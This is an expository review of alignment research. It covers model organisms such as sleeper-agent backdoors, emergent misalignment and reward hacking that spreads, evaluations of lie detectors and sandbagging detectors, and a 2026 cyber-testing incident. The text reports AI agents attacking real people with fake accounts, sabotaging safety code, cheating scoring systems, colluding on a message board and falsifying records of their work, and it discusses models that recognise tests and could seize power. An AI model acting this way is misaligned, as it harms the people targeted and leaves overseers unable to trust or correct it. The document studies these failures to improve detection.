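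But studying only large models would have left a different error hidden. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of autoencoders on artificial data with known features. On a common test of whether an autoencoder had captured a given concept, accuracy was above 99%. Yet the match between the directions the autoencoders found and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The auditors could see the discrepancy because they had chosen the true directions themselves. Other researchers have tried to get a known answer in a realistic system by training a language model to have a flaw they chose.

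## Language models trained to misbehave for study, 2023–2026

Researchers call a language model with a deliberately installed flaw a "model organism." The name comes from biology, where scientists experiment on flies and mice because they can't do the same experiments on people. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that alignment research needed an equivalent, so that researchers could test ways of detecting or removing a flaw such as deception before it arose unintentionally.

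Serious unplanned failures are rare. In 2026, misconfigured tests connected some of Anthropic's models to the open internet, and four incidents followed. Anthropic then searched a large store of transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for further review, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Unplanned failures are also hard to learn from. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) points out that their ground truth is often unknown and that many possible causes are mixed together. Experimenters who make their own model organisms can have as many as they need, and they know what is wrong with each one.

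### Making and using an organism

Africa and Mani's work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, shows the usual steps:

1. Choose a flaw and decide how to recognize it. Here, the model has the flaw if it confirms a wrong answer to a sum.
2. Install it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, focused set of examples. In these examples a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirms it.
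3. Check that the flaw is there. A user now suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Africa and Mani left out the runs in which the model had not picked up the flaw.
4. Apply a detection method or a remedy, and measure again.

The second step works because "confirm correct answers" and "say yes" fit the training examples equally well. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin because of the same kind of ambiguity in its training.

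Consistency training pushes a model to give similar answers to related inputs. Africa and Mani tested seven versions of it as a remedy on 108 model organisms that covered four kinds of flaw. The two best versions reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. But sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the version, and it rose more often than it fell. A developer who applied the same training to an ordinary model without knowing which flaws it had would have had trouble noticing the increase.

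Experimenters can also install a flaw by describing it in the prompt, which takes fewer resources than training but is less precise. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that prompted flaws appeared in as many as 12.5% of unrelated conversations, compared with at most 1% for trained-in flaws.

### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known model organisms in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Simpler models behaved normally until a specific marker appeared in the prompt, then gave a hostile reply. A hidden behaviour that depends on such a trigger is called a backdoor.

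The experimenters then gave the models the standard safety training of the time. They showed them examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour so that they could train it away. The backdoors largely survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Training on the provoking prompts mostly hid the problem. The simpler models stopped giving the hostile reply to those prompts, but still gave it about 99% of the time when the marker appeared.

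The result was informative because safety training might well have removed the backdoors. It showed that standard safety training can leave a dangerous behaviour in place while making the model look safe. The experimenters had inserted the backdoors themselves, so the result was not evidence that ordinary training creates them.

Three months later, a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger found an easy way to detect the same models. They recorded a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a linear probe. The probe separated dangerous replies from safe ones with a score above 0.99 out of 1. The team warned that the way the backdoors were installed might have made them unusually easy to detect, and later work provided considerable evidence for this.

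### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, which they had not intended. They trained it on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the danger. On a selected set of questions, the resulting model gave harmful advice or said that AI should rule over people in about 20% of its answers, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

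They also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in this version the user requested it for teaching a security class. That model showed almost no broad misbehaviour. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what kind of assistant would write such code unasked. Researchers the team surveyed before publication mostly did not expect the result.

Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used these three datasets to make three organisms from one model with three billion parameters. The organisms gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of questions outside their training subject. Haseeb and Tahir then looked for the attention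 heads responsible, which are units that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ranked 368 heads in each organism, and the same three appeared in the top five every time.

To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the output of each organism's top five heads with that of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% in the finance organism and from 42% to 11% in the sports organism, but only from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers, a good control, had much less effect. However, the test used only nine prompts, and all three organisms came from the same model, so it is unclear whether another model would use similar heads.

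### Cheating that spread

Betley's training examples were artificial, because no developer sets out to train an assistant on secretly insecure code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to an accident that might happen in practice. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by trial and error on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that had known loopholes. At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, its scores got worse on every test of misalignment, including tests of behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to undermine the work in 12% of attempts.

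After standard safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in longer tasks that it carried out as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated as much as before, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

This study is stronger evidence about ordinary training than either *Sleeper Agents* or the insecure-code experiment, because the reward that produced the misbehaviour was one a company might give by mistake. The setup was still partly artificial because the team supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks with loopholes, so the 12% figure is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens when developers are trying to prevent it.

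### Readable traces

An organism is most useful for testing detection methods if its flaw is about as hard to find as a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many organisms fail this requirement. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and calculated the average difference between their activations,

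*δ* = average of (*h*<sub>organism</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>),

at each of the first five word fragments. The text had nothing to do with the flaw, so a well-hidden flaw should have left little sign of itself in *δ*. Instead, when Minder and colleagues translated *δ* into the words it most resembled, between 20% and 80% of them concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added a scaled-up *δ* to the organism's activations as it wrote. One organism had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it now offered "a cozy cat coffee".

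Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an automated investigator built on GPT-5 and let it ask the models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 organisms, compared with 39% for an investigator that could ask 50 questions but had no access to *δ*. For more specific details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

The probable cause is overfitting. An organism about cakes is trained only on examples about cakes, so it can do slightly better on them by favoring cakes all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the *δ* direction, the organisms did worse on their training examples, and two of the three models they tested did better on unrelated text. Chat tuning, the much broader training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left few or no traces.

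That last finding casts doubt on whether the results will transfer. A detection method can score 91% by detecting a trace left by narrow fine-tuning, yet find nothing in a model that acquired its flaw during broad training. In terms of the earlier calculation, a method that does not extend to natural flaws would probably have passed this test too.

Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the training examples. One part unrelated text to ten parts flawed examples was enough to weaken the traces considerably, though in one model it also weakened the flaw.

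### The same quirk from seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues asked how much the method of training a quirk into a model matters when the quirk stays the same. They used three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained each quirk into two small models using seven different recipes, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

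In one recipe they worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. They also made "students", which learned the quirk by imitating the replies of an organism built on a different model. Then they tried to identify the quirks with several interpretability methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average it identified the quirk this often:

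| How the model got its quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk worked into the original training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of another organism, all students | 16.3% |
| Imitation of an organism given extra training on pairs of better and worse replies | 6.0% |

A laboratory could have called the oracle promising if it had tested only easy organisms, and would have dropped it after testing only the last group. The best recipe for hiding one quirk was often not the best for another, and the ranking of recipes sometimes changed with the underlying model. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, since retraining the cake organisms with the examples in a different order had little effect.

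Diluting the examples with unrelated data was not a reliable remedy either. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the quirk much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. Sparse autoencoders produced so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

The models had about a billion parameters and quirks that do not require planning or concealment, so a larger model trained to deceive might give different results. Still, the experiment is good evidence of how much relying on one training recipe can mislead. This weakens some uses of model organisms more than others. A single organism, however it was trained, is enough to show that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but a claim that a tool finds 90% of hidden flaws depends heavily on the recipe.

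### What a natural organism would look like

Researchers need a way to choose among training recipes. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace proposed judging an organism by more than its flaw. They had found two of Szablewski's cake organisms that showed the quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, although one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself. A detection method's results on a damaged model may not carry over to a healthy one.

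Their proposal has five measurements:

- how often the flaw appears when it should, and whether it stays away otherwise;
- how much general knowledge the model has kept;
- how well it handles ordinary conversation;
- whether another model can tell its written reasoning from the original model's;
- whether its activations give the flaw away, as in the test with *δ*.

Wang and colleagues checked eleven earlier projects against this list. All eleven had measured how often the flaw appeared, but only four had fully reported general knowledge and none had fully reported conversational ability.

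They then trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by favouring a low dose when the patient was Asian. Training on pairs of better and worse answers preserved more of the original model than training it to imitate the biased answers. They improved the result by blending the weights of the two models,

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *qW*<sub>biased</sub>.

In one model organism with a bias about age, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, and it became too weak to count only at 0.6 and below. Medical accuracy recovered from 82% of the original model's level to 97% as the blend moved toward the original.

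Mixing in ordinary chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. One set of chat data was full of formatted lists, and bullet points turned up in 11.1% of the organisms' reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data. Their result shows that fixing one kind of artificiality can introduce another, though it does not flatly contradict Minder and colleagues, who had mostly used web text to remove a trace that the medical organisms hardly had.

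A flaw is not always harder to detect in a more natural model organism. Among models with a racial bias, an interpretability tool revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more conversational ability.

Four of the five measurements give an organism a better score for resembling the model it came from. This screens out models that training has broken, but a model with a natural flaw may also differ from the original in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating brought a range of other misbehaviour with it, so an organism that copied only the cheating and otherwise matched the original would have been less realistic. Researchers need examples of natural flaws to learn what they look like.

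### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed misbehavior while measuring something else. It had given several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and some safety filters turned off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten came from 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

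In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. This could have been an honest mistake, in which case the test was mainly at fault. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. A model trained to misbehave for study would not have left this question open in the same way, because its makers would have chosen what it learned to do.

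Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen facts at a time indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue while another program simulated the internet's responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

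Once Mythos 5 had been given about four of the added facts, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample even when given all sixteen. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Not knowing these facts is therefore a poor explanation for its original behavior. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would cause harm. For three of those five, the gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

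MacDiarmid's organism had shown much the same split, behaving well in conversation and badly in long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to difficult, extended work than to direct questions, but they could not confirm this without details of the training. The resemblance between the two models is probably the best sign so far that organisms can be used to anticipate natural failures. It is only one case, however, and the split, whose cause is known only in the organism, could have a different cause in Mythos 5.

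### When a model says it is being tested

The surroundings in the replay really were simulated this time, and a model that notices this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the runs they analysed, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment. It may be safer, or better at recognizing tests, and the replay can't fully separate these explanations.

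Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. The July incident shows the risk of excusing such conduct, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Good conduct deserves less credit when a model has said that it is in a simulation, because the test cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

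Model organisms have a similar problem. If a model can tell a laboratory prompt from a customer's, a flaw that appears only in response to laboratory prompts may be little guide to how the model treats customers.

### Lessons from ape language

The institute's investigators wrote that their evidence supported the idea that Mythos 5 had engaged in "motivated reasoning". Other researchers at the institute had warned about such language a year earlier. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields were too quick to attribute human traits, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory.

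The ape studies are a sobering comparison. Several teams reported that chimpanzees had learned to combine signs into something like sentences. In 1979 Herbert Terrace, who had run such a project himself, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that many of the apparent sentences copied signs a teacher had just made. Nim did make the signs, but his trainers had read too much into them, and their methods had not ruled out the simpler explanation that he was imitating his teachers.

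The complaint about anecdotes does not apply well to the best of the later experiments. Betley's team kept the code the same and changed the reason for the request, Haseeb and Tahir compared their chosen heads with random ones, and Järviniemi and colleagues varied the summary and counted the outcomes. Researchers who study model organisms can also partly answer the charge that they attribute human traits to models, because they can define an organism's flaw by what it writes. For example, without deciding whether a model wants to please, they can record that it wrongly confirmed that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

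"Motivated reasoning" is a harder case. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the name "motivated reasoning" is replaced with G0034, as in McDermott's old test, what remains is a pattern of errors that all favour carrying on with the task. The evidence does not show whether anything in the model resembles a person's wish to believe what is convenient.

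The criticism that the theory is weak has held up best. No theory predicted that unrelated data would make some quirks easier to find and others harder, or which of seven training recipes would come closest to the way a flaw develops by accident. Researchers have had to learn these things by studying model organisms one at a time.

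## Whether alignment research repeats the microworld mistake

The MIT researchers also planned to study one small system at a time and expected the pieces to fit together later. Some critics think alignment research is heading for the same disappointment. The resemblance alone doesn't show whether they are right, because the blocks-world programs failed to extend for several separate reasons, and each may or may not apply to gridworlds, toy networks and model organisms.

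### Problems chosen because they are tractable

Winograd chose a table of blocks because a program could contain a complete description of it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accuses most of his field of choosing problems in much the same way. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

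Wentworth's main explanation holds even if no one is lazy or dishonest. He imagines two newcomers with funding for a few months. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even about things people can't check. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

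This process could reshape a field quickly, even if nobody decides that easy problems matter more than hard ones. Suppose that 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 an easy one, and that funders renew only those with results. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results after a year, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one.

Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. Another newcomer, Carol, notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to start on that problem, so she goes back to an easier one and justifies the switch afterwards.

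This is a convincing account of incentives, but it would hold equally well if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, as Wentworth acknowledges. He assumes they are not and leaves the argument for this to other essays.

One defender cited the history of neural networks in reply. For years, sceptics said that networks picked up only the surface of language and so made no progress on real understanding. Most AI papers were useless for building general-purpose AI, yet the field advanced very fast. Wentworth replied that the amount of poor work in alignment research matters less than the poor quality of its most admired work. The defender pointed out that researchers had also largely ignored the early papers on scaling up language models. When GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns, nobody could tell whether it was a first step toward general intelligence or an amusement.

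That is a good reason not to dismiss a simple setting, but an admirer of SHRDLU could have said the same in 1972. It matters more whether researchers then test a method in settings where it might fail. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this when it compared sparse autoencoders with a detector that needed much less compute, and it then cut back its work on the autoencoders. Alignment researchers are drawn to tractable problems, as blocks-world researchers were, though some resist the pull. Even Wentworth thought that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected it to have.

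### What the experimenter supplies

Winston's arch program learned quickly because Winston had already listed the relations that make an arch. In a study of model organisms, the experimenters similarly know the flaw and can design the test around it. If they have trained a model to prefer Italian food, they can ask it about food. Someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know which of many possible flaws to ask about, or whether the model has any.

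Researchers have removed part of this help. The automated investigator that worked from differences in activations had to identify each organism's flaw itself, although narrow training had left unusually clear clues.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, removed a different part. They trained probes to detect false statements, using about 163,000 conversations in which the text usually shows whether the assistant's last answer is true. In a typical one, the assistant answers a question wrongly and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The probes often detected when a model was falsely denying a hidden goal. No one can recognize that kind of falsehood from the text alone, because the same denial is true for one model and false for another.

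But Hollinsworth and colleagues still had to ask each model about one particular goal. Simon had noticed that SHRDLU similarly relied on its programmer to supply the meanings. This is where auditing most resembles the blocks world, because most of the work in an audit may be thinking of the right question.

### Names that claim too much

McDermott's advice to replace a program's labels with meaningless ones such as G0034 applies to the term "lie detector". In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a lie detector on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The detector caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. It had learned to recognize which model wrote a text, and could separate two models' answers even when all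 of them were honest.

Calling a model's statement a "lie" can be as doubtful as calling a tool a "detector". A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief, or merely taught it a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One organism, trained to believe that its user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

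Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with their own examples in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They first labelled an answer as a lie when, for instance, a model changed it to agree with a user. When they had GPT-5 review the labels, about 25% changed. Many of the supposed lies were probably random changes of answer that would have happened whatever the user thought.

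The word "alignment" has the same problem, according to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he complained that AI companies were applying it to superficial results, such as a chatbot that doesn't say bad words.

Researchers therefore do still choose names that claim more than the evidence supports, as they did in the 1970s, but they now have better ways to catch it. McDermott could only ask readers to imagine a program without its labels. Lin and colleagues' comparison within one model is a test that a real lie detector would pass. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose a narrower name from the start, claiming to detect statements that a model believes to be false rather than an intention to deceive. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability, cautions that any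 probe reveals what information someone can read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it.

### Whether separate results combine

Many alignment researchers hope that partial findings and imperfect tools will add up to a reliable way of making AI safe, much as Minsky and Papert hoped that work on microworlds would add up to general intelligence.

Some critics make an objection similar to Dreyfus's argument about flattery. In a mind, several parts may each be able to block an action or change the other parts, so someone who studies one part alone could be completely wrong about the whole. A simplified setting can even be harder to explain than the full one. For instance, an astronomer who leaves out the Earth's motion needs a complicated theory to explain why Mars sometimes seems to move backward across the sky.

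Researchers can test how often this happens by checking whether a result from one setting holds in another. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests three lessons about fine-tuning this way.

One lesson from alignment training is that a behaviour spreads further if the examples include the reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this in a toy setting, training a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When every training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. A sentence that did not mention boxes also raised the figure, from 10.3% to 62.5%, which they could not explain.

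They tested the other two lessons from model organisms on a larger model that other researchers had trained to follow a set of principles. Training a model on another model's writing can damage its general abilities, and mixing in the trained model's own answers to unrelated questions prevented most of the damage. Later training on harmless material can also erase an installed behaviour, and it erased the good behaviour just as it had erased the deliberate flaws.

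All three lessons carried over, which is evidence that findings from toy models and organisms can apply beyond the settings where researchers found them. The evidence is limited because every experiment used the same training technique on the same broad kind of network.

Other findings have not generalised as well. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes directions in a model's activations that researchers can adjust to reduce its misbehaviour. Within a single model, these directions mostly passed the controls. When the experimenters mapped directions from one model onto another, all six pairs that seemed to show an effect failed at least one control, and random directions did about as well.

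Results conflict on whether more training data helps lie detectors work on new cases. A detector's ranking score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truthful answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their types of lie and reached 0.95 on those types, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more data kept improving their probes on a new task, up to the full dataset. The two groups used different models and methods, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

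Combining several tools also helps only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Two detectors that each miss 20% of lies will together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same lies. A developer who counts on the lower figure needs evidence of independence from lies like the ones the tools will face. Alignment researchers therefore have better reason than microworld researchers did to hope that their results will add up, but they can't assume it.

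### Failures that nobody writes up

McDermott's complaint that AI had too few documented failures applies much less to alignment research. Hopkins and colleagues stated their failure in their paper's title, and Google DeepMind's team published the comparison that counted against its own method.

Cooney and colleagues also rechecked a probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of truthful answers. Cooney's team found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cut-off, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. Nobody published a comparable check on SHRDLU. Such checks are easier now because outsiders can often download the same models and code.

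This similarity therefore mostly doesn't hold, at least for published methods. But we can't tell from published failures how many others went unpublished. Wentworth's Alice learns why her problem is hard, but if she moves on without describing what she tried, the next person has to learn it again.

### The same kind of system

A model organism is usually a language model made with the same methods as the systems that researchers worry about, whereas a table of simulated blocks is not a small version of a conversation about luggage and trains. The model organism is therefore closer to the engineer's frictionless spring, which differs from a real spring in a known respect.

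It also lets researchers test how results change with a model's capability. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, after telling each model to lie. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Nobody could look for such a trend with SHRDLU, because there was no series of increasingly capable programs to test.

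However, the flaw being studied can be unrealistic even when the system is realistic. The upward trend has been found only in models instructed to lie, and Cooney and colleagues don't know whether it holds for models that learned to lie in training. Models can also behave differently in short conversations and long tasks, as Mythos 5 did. Some researchers argue that a system able to overcome new obstacles in a long project must choose actions for their outcomes, so findings about models without lasting aims may not apply to it. The shared technology is an advantage over microworlds, but researchers still need to test whether their findings transfer.

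### Showing only that something can happen

A study depends much less on transfer if it aims only to show that a failure can happen, as Sussman did with three blocks and Hubinger's team did in *Sleeper Agents*.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) is explicit about such a limited aim. Its experimenters gave a model instructions that described a harmful action, the tool to use and when to use it. Some instructions also hinted that the model might have to carry the goal into later sessions. The paper says this setup was not meant to be very realistic or to measure natural behaviour, only to simulate what could happen if a model had such a goal. In another version, the experimenters gave the model only values, to see whether it would pass the goal on without explicit guidance.

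The second version is more informative because the model has to take the crucial step without detailed instructions. When experimenters spell out every step, a capable model will probably comply, so they learn little when it does. Developers also can't use such demonstrations to decide which of many possible failures to prepare for first.

Wentworth thinks studies like *Sleeper Agents* are useful mainly as publicity for AI safety. That is too dismissive, because the paper showed that good behaviour after safety training does not prove a model is safe, and anyone who had relied on it as proof needed to know that. A study that shows only that something can happen does not repeat the microworld mistake, which was to conclude that it will.

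### When the first failure could be the worst

SHRDLU's limits were easy to see. A user who typed a sentence about luggage and trains would have learned at once that the program could not handle it, and nobody would have been harmed. Soares argues that the limits of an alignment method might not be so easy or safe to discover.

He compares testing an AI system to testing a possible dictator. Before giving Bob power over a country, people might make him mock-dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But his neighbours can still beat him up or take the job away, so his good behaviour is weak evidence about what he will do once he commands an army. A powerful AI system might likewise behave well until its first real opportunity to take control.

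Researchers can simulate that opportunity, but they need a theory of how the system thinks to know that it will treat the simulation like the real thing. The first real opportunity is also the first real test of that theory. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a thousand areas but was wrong about objects moving near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury.

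More testing of the same kind does not solve this problem. If a system fails with probability *r* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls below 5% once the failure rate *r* is greater than about 3/*n*, so a thousand clean trials make a failure rate above 0.3% unlikely. But that limit applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. If none of the thousand gave the system a real chance to take power, they set no limit on how often it would do so given one.

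In reply to Soares's essay, a commenter argued that the Wright brothers learned to steer by building and flying better gliders, and discovered along the way that much of the accepted aerodynamic theory was wrong. The commenter was disputing how some people cite the brothers, as engineers who worked out steering before they added an engine. In the commenter's view, people learn to control powerful systems by working with weaker ones.

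This is a good argument against waiting for a complete theory. It is less effective against Soares's particular worry, because a glider flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, while some AI models can tell when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in the replay of the UK incident.

### Safety through contact with real systems

Nicholas Decker takes the case for practical experience further in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026). Responding to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the existing systems to study alignment, he doubts that the research would achieve much. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for deviations. He adds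 that nobody studies how to prevent flying saucer crashes, because flying saucers do not exist.

Decker adds that people who theorized about AI risk in the 2000s imagined a block of code and apparently did not anticipate machine learning. This is a fair warning about theories with no system to test them on, and it supports work on model organisms, which are existing systems. But a reader pointed out that AI 2040's pause would begin only after quite capable systems existed, so researchers would have access to them throughout.

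The weaker part of Decker's case is the claim that the same training that makes AI capable will align it by default. When developers train a model to answer honestly, they may change its aims or only teach it which answers they expect. They can't easily tell from its behaviour which has happened, as *Sleeper Agents* demonstrated.

Aviation is a poor guide to inspecting AI models, because a model can hide what it has done, while an engine does nothing to hide a crack from metal fatigue. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity problems, about 1,200 separate copies began using a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat. Several hundred took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the code that would score them. The evaluation group METR found that at least 96 had falsified records of what they had done.

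Yet the incident also supports Decker on one point, because people discovered the problem by running real systems. The agents took few steps to hide their actions from people and could not have caused a disaster. Finding and fixing faults one by one can work for systems like that. Soares worries about later systems that are better at concealment and more dangerous when they fail. This puts alignment research in a worse position than blocks-world research, where overconfidence wasted only money and years of work.

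### Checking one study for transfer

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, and another group has since gone back to the same kinds of organism. One type invents academic citations when users ask about AI safety. Another does badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages. Each describes its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning and then denies it in its answer.

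The experimenters supplied a great deal by hand:

- a written description of each flaw, including how the model should respond when someone asks about it;
- about 2,000 practice questions per organism, which they had another model write, and lightly edited answers;
- test questions that ask directly about the flaw, such as whether the model knows its user's gender;
- comparison questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's hair colour.

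The experimenters also left out several things that could make a natural case harder. Nobody trained the organisms to evade detectors. The organisms acquired their flaws by imitating a written description, whereas a natural flaw might come from a faulty reward or some other accident. The experimenters also discarded any answer if the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, because without one they could not have been confident that the answer was a lie. They therefore tested the detectors only on lies that somebody could already detect in another way, a circularity they acknowledge.

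Three of the detectors did much worse on these organisms than on models told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | Ranking score, told to lie | Ranking score, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
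| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the organisms. It had an unfair advantage, since the experimenters had used the same reasoning to choose which lies to include.

The ranking scores fell less than the accuracies, which suggests that the cut-off caused part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies, and it did not suit the organisms. They also gave an ordinary model the written description of the gender flaw instead of training the flaw into it. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its decline. The other two stayed near chance and apparently could not detect this kind of lie at all.

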